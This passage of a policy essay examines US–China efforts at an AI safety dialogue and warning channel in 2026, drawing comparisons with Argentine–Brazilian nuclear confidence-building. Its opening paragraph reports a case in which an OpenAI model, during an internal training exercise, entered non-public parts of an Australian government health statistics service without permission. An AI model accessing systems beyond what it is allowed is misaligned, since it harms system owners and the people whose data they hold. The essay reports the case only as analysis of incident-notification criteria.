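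A recent case shows how hard the criteria would be to write. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. No Chinese system was involved, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. But an American model had entered a foreign government's computers without permission, and Beijing would probably want to know whether the same could happen to its own.

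ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. This separate plan overlaps somewhat with the one on AI, so officials would have to know which line to use if a military AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan.

A warning channel can help even when the parties distrust each other, because a government often wants its rival to know that an accident was an accident. Argentina's president wrote to Brazil's before announcing in 1983 that his country had enriched uranium. The letter did not show whether Argentina was hiding anything else, and an AI warning channel couldn't show what either side was hiding, since each would choose what to report.

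### The November round and the Miami summit

By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the first meeting of their AI dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter had asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

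By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, or the governments may have decided to count the leaders' conversation as the round. Either way, the governments did not publish an agenda, a list of participants or a date for the following round, which would have been an easy way to show that the dialogue was becoming routine. Argentina and Brazil's working group, by comparison, was meeting several times a year soon after the presidents created it.

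Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. The publicly announced agenda is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with it to build trust.

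### Unofficial dialogues

The official talks have been intermittent, but some unofficial ones have continued through changes of government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019, mainly to discuss military uses of AI. The participants have included former officials and retired officers. In 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms. It was a modest project, but it looks more useful now that the two governments use different names for the same technology.

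Leading scientists have gone further than either government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers such as the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Andrew Yao, from China. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, they called for independent research into ways of verifying other countries' claims about AI safety. However, they have no authority to give anyone access to a data centre.

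People who want more official contact sometimes defend it in ways that could damage it. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that former American officials had argued that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but a Chinese security official would see it as a reason to send people who know very little to the talks.

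Brookings also held a discussion in October 2026 on practical steps for the official dialogue, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could slow even those.

The Brookings and Tsinghua experts have been meeting for seven years. Argentine and Brazilian nuclear officials had held regular technical exchanges for almost nine years when their presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu in 1985.
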